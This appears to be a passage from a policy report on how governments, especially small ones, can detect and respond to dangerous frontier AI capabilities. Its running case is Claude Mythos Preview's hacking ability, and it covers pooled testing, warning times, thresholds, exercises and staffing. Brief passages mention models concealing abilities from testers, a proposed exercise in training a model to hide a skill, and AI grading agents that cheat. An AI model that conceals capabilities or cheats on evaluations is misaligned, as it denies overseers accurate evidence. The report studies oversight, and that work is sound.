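Most governments have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction. They can buy access to a new model the day it is released, download open-weight models and read public reports. Unless they have something to offer or withhold, they normally cannot test a model before release or with its safeguards off, or learn how a company uses it internally. Britain offers skilled testers, and the EU can fine companies that want access to its large market. Even the EU had to approach Anthropic in May to get its banks tested for weaknesses that Mythos might find, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026). A country of five million people has even less leverage, but it has three main options.

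| | Its own tests | Pooled testing | Reliance on an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest information | Usually at public release | Before release, if the group has access | Whenever the ally decides to share it |
| Main cost | Specialists and computing power | A share of both, plus time spent agreeing on methods | Little money, but some independence |
| Main weakness | Safeguards may hide an ability | More members can leak, and one may delay a warning | The ally may hold back or be wrong |
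| Best use | Local systems that nobody else will test | Expensive general tests | Findings from secret intelligence |

The differences in timing can determine whether a warning is useful. Suppose an American company releases a dangerous model on 1 October, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 February. As in the earlier example, hospitals need 90 days to replace the software at risk. If a country tests the first model itself and finishes on 22 October, it has 102 days before the open-weight model arrives, which is enough, provided the first model's safeguards did not hide the danger from the testers. If the country instead relies on an ally that knew on 15 September but spent 60 days securing its own systems before sharing the result, it has 79 days, which is too few. A pool with access before release could have warned every member in September.

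Pooled testing is therefore the best main source for most small countries, as long as its members agree in advance how quickly they will share a dangerous result. If five governments each built one simulated network as demanding as Zero Energy and exchanged them, each would have five for roughly the price of one. The pool could limit leaks by sharing only the conclusions with every member and leaving each task with the member that built it.

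A small country still needs a few specialists of its own to understand warnings from abroad and know which of its systems they affect. In February 2017, researchers told the chip maker Infineon about a flaw in how its chips generated encryption keys. Estonia, which had issued about 750,000 identity cards with those chips, did not hear from the researchers until the end of August. Its specialists understood the warning and knew which of the country's systems it affected. They moved the cards to a different kind of cryptography through remote updates, and in November the government suspended the certificates on cards that people had not updated.

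## Turning evidence into timely warnings

The researchers who warned Estonia described one flaw that the country's specialists could check. Officials who follow frontier AI are more likely to have a test result, a company briefing, some news reports and an expert who thinks the danger is exaggerated. They have to turn these into a statement that a health minister can act on.

Such a statement needs a claim, a level of confidence, the evidence on each side, and what would change the analysts' minds. The claim should be specific enough that someone can later check whether it was right.

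In mid-June 2026, for example, an analyst could have written a judgement about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. Two forecasts made that month were about how soon criminals would have something similar. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, predicted that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Fortune (2026) quoted Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's policy chief, who expected Chinese open-weight models with these skills within a year to 18 months. The percentages below are illustrative.

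| | The danger | The date |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A model this skilled, without safeguards, could take over a small hospital's network for a criminal who already has a foothold | Criminals will be able to download such a model by the end of 2026 |
| Confidence | 90% | 60% |
| Evidence for | Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts | Stamos's forecast |
| Evidence against | Nobody was defending that network | Clark's forecast |
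| What would change it | Repeated failure against a network with a security team | An open-weight model that takes over the same network, or a long pause in Chinese releases |

If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 54% (0.9 × 0.6). A minister who hears "criminals could take over hospitals by Christmas" should know that the analysts think this only slightly more likely than not.

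### Several reports from one source

On 28 April, California's Cybersecurity Integration Center warned public bodies about the model in a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). Almost everything in the bulletin about the model's abilities came from Anthropic, although it also lists Reuters and the security firms Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks as sources. Reuters supplied the news that unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside vendor, and Palo Alto Networks is cited for how Anthropic describes its own model. The advice to repair critical flaws faster and divide up networks was still sensible, and agencies had no reason to wait for better evidence before following it.

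Officials can badly misjudge a claim if they count reports that share a source as independent. Suppose they think a claim is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Three independent reports raise them to 27 to 4, or about 87%. If all three repeat the same announcement, the probability should stay at about 43%.

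Independent reviewers can also reuse each other's evidence. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen benchmarks, including UK AISI's tests and scores that companies had published, so an official who counted UK AISI's results and Epoch AI's index as separate confirmations would have counted some results twice. Much of the jump that Epoch AI found came from four sources: UK AISI's simulated networks, a benchmark that Anthropic built, and two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic had supported the development of both academic benchmarks, according to its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The scores may still be accurate, but they provide less independent evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests.

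Analysts can guard against this by recording who ran each test, who supplied the model and who paid, then counting the separate origins of the evidence instead of the documents. Copied mistakes also help to trace an origin. Cal-CSIC's bulletin dated the model's preview to 14 April, a week after the actual date, so a later briefing that gives the same date probably relied on the bulletin.

### How far the capability had jumped

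Hackers need to find a flaw in software and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI judged these skills separately and found a clear jump only in exploitation. On its index, which mostly measures exploitation, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

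Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equal. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which performed similarly. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

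Defenders without access to Mythos could therefore start searching with the models they already had, though they would have to spend more time checking the results.

### Who in the US government knew what

Company documents and press reports show the latest date by which officials knew something. They may have known earlier.

- **24 February.** Anthropic made an early version available to its own staff, according to the model's system card. The card adds that government organisations were among the outside testers, but does not name them or date their access. No public document shows that any official knew of the model this early.
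- **Late March.** Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on 29 March. Fortune (2026) later put the first warnings at least a month before 10 April, citing Axios, but the March report gives no starting date.
- **About a week before the launch.** Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent company, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms about AI security and how to respond to cyberattacks (Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026)).
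- **7 April.** Anthropic announced the model and restricted it to selected partners. It told Platformer that it had already briefed CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American banks, power plants and other infrastructure. The same day, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned bank chiefs at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).
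- **21 April.** Axios reported that the NSA was using the model and that the Treasury was negotiating for access. CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA still had no access.
- **June.** President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. A week later Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, on general release. Federal technology leaders were complaining that the National Cyber Director's office had not properly briefed them on how to scan for flaws with Mythos, according to Defense One (2026).
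- **Early July.** CISA was using Mythos to search government software for flaws, three people told Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).
- **3 August.** The White House said the order's framework was complete, but not when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

The most senior officials therefore knew early, and at least one of them warned the banks within hours of the announcement. CISA was in a worse position. Security teams at power companies often rely on it to tell them what to fix first. CISA could learn from a briefing that the danger existed, but it needed the model itself to find out which systems were vulnerable.

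### How much warning was usable

A warning is useful only if enough time remains to act on it:

usable warning time = (date of wide availability − date of detection) − time needed to act

For Mythos, "wide availability" could mean either of two dates. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5 on 9 June, but its safeguards diverted risky requests to a weaker model. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which UK AISI found about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. The table uses 1 November, the earliest possible date for the Kimi release. As in the earlier example, it assumes that hospitals need 90 days to replace vulnerable software.

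| Government starts work on | Usable days before 9 June | Usable days before 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use | 15 | 160 |
| 29 March, officials had warnings by now | −18 | 127 |
| 7 April, public announcement | −27 | 118 |
| 2 June, executive order signed | −83 | 62 |
| 1 August, deadline for the framework | Too late | 2 |

If Fable 5's safeguards had failed completely, even the private warnings of late March would have come too late for the hospitals. Only a government that knew about the model when Anthropic's staff began using it would have had time to spare. The safeguards gave defenders nearly five more months, but a government that waited for the framework before telling hospitals to start would have used up almost all of that time.

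Officials also had to guess the release date. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) said the company had yet to develop the safeguards it needed for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 seven days later. An analyst who relied on the public statement would have expected a later release. Officials should ask developers directly for their earliest plausible release date and ask them to report any change.

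The time needed to act is also uncertain, because repairs can form a queue. Anthropic says that by 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75 of them. Each repair took two weeks on average. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. If maintainers fixed 75 every six weeks, clearing the remaining 1,282 would take about two years, or six months at four times that rate. The real rate may well be higher, since many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. A government can gain usable time by paying for more maintainers, as well as by detecting dangerous models earlier.

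The open weights arrived about seven months after the April announcement, much closer to Stamos's forecast of six months than to Clark's of a year or more. However, Stamos was talking about finding bugs, whereas UK AISI tested attacks on networks.

### Thresholds with a planned response

A threshold saves time if officials have already agreed what to do when a model crosses it. A simple plan for hacking might look like this:

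| Result | Planned response | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model takes over an undefended test network | Give the cyber agency access to the model | Head of the testing body | 2 days |
| A model takes over a network with a security team on duty | Tell hospitals and power companies to bring repairs forward | Head of the cyber agency | 7 days |
| An open-weight model does either | Warn the public and put emergency staff on call | Responsible minister | 1 day |

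The obvious benefit of the plan above is speed. The US government took eight weeks after the Mythos announcement to issue an executive order, then gave officials another 60 days to choose a threshold. Under the plan, CISA would have had the model within two days of the first alarming test.

A threshold agreed in advance also helps officials resist pressure. Before there is a result, nobody knows which company will reach the threshold first, so a fair rule is easier to agree on. Once a result is known, the developer has a launch date and anxious investors, and may have friends in government. A minister could still override the plan, but would have to give written reasons.

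However, officials may set thresholds for the wrong dangers. Anthropic, for example, assessed Mythos Preview under its own safety policy for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Its decision to withhold the model, the year's best-known restriction of a model, was a judgement that the policy's thresholds had not required.

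Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level hacking tasks that UK AISI set it, although no model had completed any before April 2025. Every new model would soon meet a threshold tied to those tasks. Faulty tasks can also make a very high threshold, such as 98%, impossible to reach. A plan should therefore name the next test before the current one becomes too easy, and it should expire if nobody renews it.

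An exact number can also give false confidence. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and testers run a model ten times. A model whose true rate is 50% will succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such tests, and officials might wrongly conclude that it is well below the threshold.

These problems are good reasons to automate responses that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, and to leave more disruptive ones to judgement. Little is lost if the cyber agency gets access to a model that proves harmless. Blocking a product based on ten test runs is much harder to justify, so reaching the threshold for that should trigger an urgent decision, and whoever makes it should be shown the evidence and its weaknesses.

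### The argument of "The Closing Window"

The consequences of learning about an AI capability too late could be worse than a few months of repairs. *The Closing Window* argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development altogether, and that they should track capabilities while they can still act on what they learn.

The argument starts from the possibility that major governments will one day want to stop or slow the training of more powerful models. They could do this most easily while training needs tens of thousands of chips in a few large data centres. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, they would have to control its use, which is much harder because a few chips can run it. Its developer could not prove that every copy was gone, and nobody could recall published weights. Since nobody knows in advance which model will be dangerous, the paper recommends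 acting early, with measures including mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and tracking of chips.

The claim about published weights is the strongest part of the argument, and it already applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other parts are less final, because the paper classes both the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal of inspections as reversible. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

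It is harder to judge whether the window is closing overall. Smuggled chips, more efficient training methods and training spread across many sites all make restraint more difficult. But the American government became more willing to intervene in 2026. In June, a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models, and in November the department extended its chip controls to remote use. These powers work much better on American companies and chips than on a Chinese model running on Chinese hardware.

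The paper's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is also very broad. It includes models that can substantially help build a directly harmful one, and models that somebody could modify to do so. AI agents already do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so on a strict reading of this definition, the best time to act may have passed. Governments would then need tracking mainly to prepare defences, which is a more modest purpose than preserving the option of a halt.

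The paper's recommendations are in some tension with its doubts about measurement. Besides criticizing benchmarks, it says that work on how AI could cause harm is at an early stage and that there are no clear points of no return. If so, even good tracking may not show when to impose restraints, and a rule of acting early could justify a halt at almost any time. The paper answers that governments should take precautions now, as a kind of insurance. This works well for incident reports and whistleblower protection, which cost little and are useful even if no halt is ever necessary. It is less persuasive for limits on selling chips to small buyers, which would burden those buyers immediately.

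### False alarms and missed warnings

Dangerous models are rare, so even a good test will produce many false alarms. Suppose officials test 40 models a year and two are dangerous. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will produce on average 1.8 correct alarms and 3.8 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. If officials repeat the test on every flagged model and the errors are independent, 81% of the models flagged twice will be dangerous. The second test adds much less if it uses the same tasks and tools, because it will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

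A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably false. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the danger is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If urgent checks at hospitals cost £2 million and would prevent £100 million of damage, they are worthwhile at any probability above 2%. If disconnecting patient systems would cost £50 million and prevent the same damage, the probability must be above 50%. But each false alarm also makes people slower to respond to the next warning, and those who issue warnings should take that into account.

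People will also trust a warning less if they can't check it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the number of flaws that Anthropic's project had found, but objected that almost none had a fix and that the company would not release details. Anthropic had a reason for the delay, because the software industry normally waits 90 days before disclosing a flaw to give people time to repair it. A government could help by letting a few independent experts examine the evidence and confirm publicly that the warning is sound.

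It is hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false, because a successful warning also ends with no catastrophe. When none followed GPT-5.5's launch, some people concluded that the fears about Mythos had been exaggerated, but defenders had been repairing software for weeks, which may have helped prevent one. Analysts can judge a warning better by checking intermediate predictions, such as how many serious flaws defenders would find and when an open-weight model would match the closed one.

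The missed warnings before Mythos Preview are easier to recognise in hindsight. Late in 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents to attack roughly 30 targets, with AI doing 80–90% of the tactical work. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that Claude Opus 4.6 had already marked a notable jump in cyber skill in February 2026. Officials could not have predicted exactly what was coming in April from this evidence, but it was enough to justify modest preparations, such as arranging CISA's access to the next model in advance.

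### Exercises that test awareness

Egan and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises, in which officials, companies and nonprofits talk through an invented crisis. These exercises show whether people know whom to call. They can't show whether anyone would have noticed the crisis, because the participants know from the start that there is one. More demanding exercises could test that as well:

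- **A planted finding.** Two or three managers slip an invented test result into the normal flow of reports. They time how long it takes to become an instruction that a hospital technician could follow, and stop it before it leaves the government. With the 120-day gap in the earlier example, anything over 30 days is a failure.
- **A hidden ability.** A developer gives government testers a model that it has trained to conceal a harmless skill. If the testers miss the skill, they should be less confident when they report that other models lack dangerous ones.
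- **Repeated sources.** Analysts receive five reports, four of which come from the same company announcement, and state how confident they are. The organisers compare their answer with that of a second group that received only the announcement and the fifth report. The two should be close.
- **A replay.** A team that did not work on an old case receives only the documents available at the time, with the names changed, and writes a judgement. The organisers then compare it with what later tests found.
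- **Recorded forecasts.** Before each major release, testers write down the results they expect and how likely they think each one is. Over a few years, about 70% of the things they called 70% likely should have happened.
- **An urgent request for access.** The cyber agency asks, without notice and on a weekend, to test a restricted model within 48 hours. In March 2026, this exercise could have shown that CISA had no arrangement for getting Mythos Preview, while there was still time to make one.

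## Building and staffing the monitoring body

The monitoring body has to run those exercises, test the models, read the companies' filings and sign the warnings. A government can give this work to a standards agency, a security service, a regulator or a dedicated institute. The choice affects what companies will disclose, which secrets the staff can use, and whether the public believes the findings.

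### Four possible homes

The ratings in this table are judgements, and a good director or a bad law could change any of them.

| Home | Companies' trust | Access to secrets | Public credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency, such as NIST | High, because it cannot punish them | Limited; it borrows cleared specialists | Good while it publishes |
| Security service, such as the NSA | Mixed; it keeps secrets well but may want a model's hacking skill for itself | Full | Low, because outsiders cannot check its work |
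| Regulator, such as the EU AI Office | Low, because a frank answer can lead to a fine | Usually little | Good, because courts can review what it does |
| Independent institute with its own board and budget | High, if the law protects what companies tell it | Depends on agreements with other agencies | Highest, though ministers may ignore it |

The National Transportation Safety Board is an independent body of this kind in American aviation. It investigates crashes but cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It began inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress separated it in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies freely. The drawback is that the Federal Aviation Administration can decline its recommendations.

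A monitoring body fits awkwardly inside a ministry that promotes the industry being monitored. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. CAISI has a milder version of this problem because its parent department exists to help American business.

Giving testers enforcement powers lets them compel developers to provide information. When OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents that the EU AI Office thought insufficient, the office could demand more, which UK AISI could not have done. But engineers who know that a tester can fine their employer will leave its questions to the lawyers. Whether to combine the two roles is becoming a pressing question in Britain. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. A sensible compromise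 would give the testers a legal right to see models and leave penalties to another office. A written rule would specify which findings the testers must pass on to that office, such as an imminent danger or a knowingly false statement.

Governments also have to decide between one centre and several. People who can test a frontier model are scarce, so spreading them across agencies may leave each with too few. Yet no single centre can employ the best experts on warheads, viruses and banking. Egan and colleagues propose that the Commerce Department's centre lead on AI risks across government, with other agencies supplying specialists. They point out that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies held the relevant intelligence, but in separate places. IFP suggests a similar hub, which would send evaluations of cyber risks to the NSA and CISA, biological risks to the Centers for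 Disease Control and Prevention, and financial risks to the Treasury.

A second centre is still useful as a backup. After the American centre stopped publishing in 2026, much of the best public evidence on American models came from a British institute.

### Three bodies compared

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
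| Mandate | Evaluate frontier models, especially for national security risks; develop standards | Research the risks of advanced AI and inform governments | Supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act |
| Power to compel | None | None | Can demand information and access to models; the Commission can fine |
| Money | $10 million a year | £66 million a year (about $88 million), with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $54.2 million to begin operations |
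| Staff | "Tiny", in the Associated Press's description | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | More than 100 experts in late 2025 |
| Publications | Model evaluations, until 2026 | Model evaluations, trend reports, an account of its own accident | Guidelines and, through the Commission, a list of models with systemic risk |

The British annual figures come from AISI itself, which also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The extra £120 million is part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the amount but not how many years it covers, so readers can't simply add it to the annual budget. The European sum was a one-off and is also hard to compare with the others.

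Even CAISI's small budget has been less secure than it looks. According to Egan and colleagues, Congress set aside up to $10 million for 2024, and a federal technology fund then promised another $10 million. The second sum was closer to a loan, because agencies usually have to repay that fund within five years.

They put the full cost of one employee at about $342,000 a year, assuming a salary of $190,000 plus 80% for benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computing. If the centre also spent $5 million a year on computing, as they recommend, it could afford about 15 people. They propose a budget of $59.2 million and 100 staff. IFP proposes at least $84 million and has recommended 184 staff.

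### CAISSI's year

CAISI spent most of 2026 without a settled leader. In April a new director lost the job within days, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Chris Fall, a former head of science at the Department of Energy, then took over, but he resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a Commerce Department official said the appointment was interim from the start, so the resignation alone is weak evidence of a quarrel. But officials expected to name a successor within weeks, and in November NIST's director was still filling in.

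The centre also began publishing less. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about press reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its test results. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked that the centre keep working alongside the NSA and publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models. Results from the centre's joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out that summer, so the halt was not complete at first. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

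In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

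Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan experts should do this work. Others answered that staff close to the president would have more influence, and perhaps more money.

Britain's experience gives the second view some support. UK AISI advertises its backing from the prime minister's office, and its budget is growing. Its leaders can also address the prime minister directly and in public, as when the institute posted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on its website. A testing body can therefore be close to the head of government without being silenced. In the American case, however, funding had not increased by November, when the centre's allocation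 was still $10 million.

The critics have the stronger argument, because Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. If the testers work for the people who decide whether to object to a release, those people can shape the evidence for their own decision. They could exaggerate a danger as easily as hide one. An informal reporting line makes this harder to detect, because it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

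One possible remedy is to copy statistical agencies, which announce publication dates in advance so that a minister who delays bad figures has to do so openly. A testing body could likewise commit to publishing at least a short finding within, say, 60 days of each major model release, and log every change that anyone outside the test team requests. These rules protect the findings better than they protect the staff. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures.

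### The NSA's growing role

The NSA gained influence as CAISSI lost it. In May the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, and Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) interpreted the administration's plans as favouring the intelligence agencies. The June order then let the NSA's director decide which models are dangerous enough to count as covered.

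Supporters of NSA testing have a strong practical case. The agency employs many of the government's best hackers and codebreakers, and can compare a model's attack with secret ones. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools, as Defense One (2026) reported. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with both the skills and the staff to attack the best models in tests. That may be true of hacking, but the NSA's advantage partly reflects what the government has chosen to fund. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May on a budget that is very small by NSA standards.

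Himes's argument is also about giving the NSA tools to use, which is different from having it judge them on everyone's behalf. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that access could mean using a model through the company's service, running it on government computers or testing it for security. The article also reports that the NSA was already trying out versions of Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that wants a capability for its own operations may be slow to tell the developer to remove it.

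The NSA's place in government creates another conflict. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was fighting the company in court over limits on military use. Although the NSA kept using Anthropic's models, a company in that position might reasonably doubt that the agency would judge its next model on technical grounds alone.

It would also struggle to prove otherwise. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objecting that the NSA decides using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Giving a few outside experts security clearances to review disputed decisions would answer much of this objection without exposing the tests.

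VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names no sources for this, and the public record confirms only a few interventions, such as those in June. Outsiders cannot check the rest, which is a drawback of giving this work to the NSA.

A civilian centre could also fill a gap in the NSA-led programme by testing open-weight models. In August the White House told developers that the programme would leave these models out, and CAISI has tested them before.

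Britain has connected its intelligence agencies and its model testers differently. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI. The institute's previous interim director had also been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Companies therefore deal with a civilian body that publishes findings, and the intelligence agencies get access through it. This looks like the better arrangement for most countries, provided the institute tells companies which agencies will use their models and for what.

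### How many people the work takes

The number of testers depends on a few quantities that officials can estimate. Suppose six developers each release six models a year, and the body tests every model in four domains: hacking, biology, chemistry and automated AI research. Suppose also that one test in one domain takes three person-weeks. The total is

6 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 432 person-weeks

If each tester works 44 weeks a year after leave and training, the body needs about ten full-time testers for testing alone. The other rows below rest on equally rough assumptions.

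| Task | Assumption | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test new models | As above | 432 | 9.8 |
| Build new tests | One large test per domain, each taking four people 22 weeks | 352 | 8.0 |
| Retest models with better tools | Each model once, at one person-week per domain | 144 | 3.3 |
| Supervise runs at all hours | One person always on duty | 233 | 5.3 |
| Total | | 1,161 | 26.4 |

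The body also needs managers, lawyers, security staff and people who talk to companies and ministries. In Egan and colleagues' 100-person plan, 55 are subject experts or scientists. At the same proportion, 26 testers would mean a staff of about 48, costing $16 million a year excluding computing time. That is already more than CAISSI's whole allocation, and it doesn't pay for anyone to read incident reports or examine foreign data centres. The proposals for 100 or 184 staff are therefore not extravagant.

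An average also understates the staff needed just before a release. UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. A body needs 15 people to complete four tests in four days if each test takes 15 person-days. If two developers finish models in the same week, it needs 30. It can keep spare staff, borrow staff or test fewer domains, and it should decide which in advance.

### Pay and borrowed staff

People who can test a frontier model can usually also help to build one, which pays much better. In NIST's budget request for 2025, the best-paid post in AI evaluation earned $164,000. Egan and colleagues found that a job on OpenAI's evaluation team in November 2025 paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. That is 22% to 126% more, before counting the shares. The $190,000 salary in Egan and colleagues' own plan is close to the most that the ordinary federal pay scale allows, but it is still below OpenAI's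 range.

A special pay scale is the most direct remedy. OpenAI's federal blueprint recommends hiring powers like those of the office that handed out American chip subsidies, which would let the centre recruit faster and pay more. Raising 26 testers from $164,000 to $285,000, the middle of OpenAI's range, would cost about $4 million a year including benefits. That is two-fifths of CAISI's present budget but only 5% of the one IFP proposes. Colleagues on normal pay may resent the special scale, and other agencies would lose people to the centre. Even the higher salaries would rarely match the value of shares in a successful start-up, so the work itself has to attract people too. A government tester can see models from every company and use secret government information that no company has. UK AISI has already recruited leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

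The blueprint also suggests tours of duty for experienced researchers. These bring in current knowledge quickly. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so any model that a visitor from one of them might test belongs to either the visitor's employer or a competitor. Visitors from companies are therefore best used to build tools and train staff, without access to other developers' unreleased models. Researchers from universities and nonprofits can safely do more. The United States already has a scheme for lending them to federal agencies, though it does not cover ordinary companies.

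A federally funded research and development centre is a privately run organisation that does long-term research for the government. There were 44 in late 2025. These centres can often pay more than the civil service, and have access to government data and facilities that ordinary contractors do not. MITRE, a nonprofit, already runs one on cybersecurity for the Commerce Department, so CAISI could use it without waiting for a new law. Egan and colleagues want these centres to complement the government's own experts, since some classified work has to be done within government. The government also needs enough in-house expertise to tell when a centre's report is poor.

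Ordinary contractors are quicker to hire and can help during busy periods. But many firms that test frontier models also work for the developers, and a firm that earns most of its income from one company may judge that company's models too leniently. The government should ask every bidder for a list of clients. It should also own the tests, or it may have to pay for them again next year.

### Letting AI agents do some of the testing

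AI agents could ease the shortage more than any of these. They can set up networks, repeat runs and read thousands of records overnight. If they cut each test from three person-weeks to one, the 432 person-weeks would fall to 144, enough work for three or four people. UK AISI already uses models to mark written answers, and under the OpenAI blueprint, outside assessors would use AI as well.

AI agents are less reliable at judging the results. Even the best models fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's trial. An agent that grades hacking tests also has to detect when another agent has cheated.

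People can recheck a random sample of the grades. If they find no mistakes in 300 out of 10,000, the formula used earlier for failed tests puts the error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Up to about 100 grades could still be wrong, possibly including the grade for a dangerous run. Staff should therefore read every surprising result themselves, and occasionally plant a known fault to see whether the agents find it.

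Grading a model with an AI agent from the same developer creates a conflict of interest, and the agent may share the model's blind spots. Using the agent through the developer's own service could also expose the test questions to the developer. A government can avoid both problems by running another developer's open-weight model on its own computers, though that model will usually be weaker than the one it is grading.

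### Conflicts of interest

Testers may own shares in a company whose model they are judging. American law already forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings. Officials usually sell the shares or stay out of the case. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and if two of a team's three biologists hold shares from working at the same developer, staying out leaves only one to test its models. A better rule would require new employees to agree, when hired, to a date for selling. A trustee would hold the shares until then, and the body would publish which models each tester may not test.

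Past jobs are a weaker conflict of interest. Jade Leung, whose promotion was announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026), once led OpenAI's governance team. That background helps her know what to ask a company, and such a body would be hard to staff without people like her. It is still reasonable to keep former employees away from their old company's models for a year or two, and to have someone without industry ties review the final report.

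Institutions can have conflicts of interest too. IFP wants the American centre to be able to sign contracts with frontier companies, for example to subsidise computing for their safety teams. The centre would then test companies it also supported, and bad results might make its spending look foolish. Another office could award the money instead.

In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new national biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), while the government is investing £100 million. If the companies gave the full amount, they would contribute twice as much as the government. The laboratory could publish the terms of the companies' support, refuse any resources that a company could withdraw mid-project, and leave any testing of the donors' models to others.

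### Staff who leave for industry

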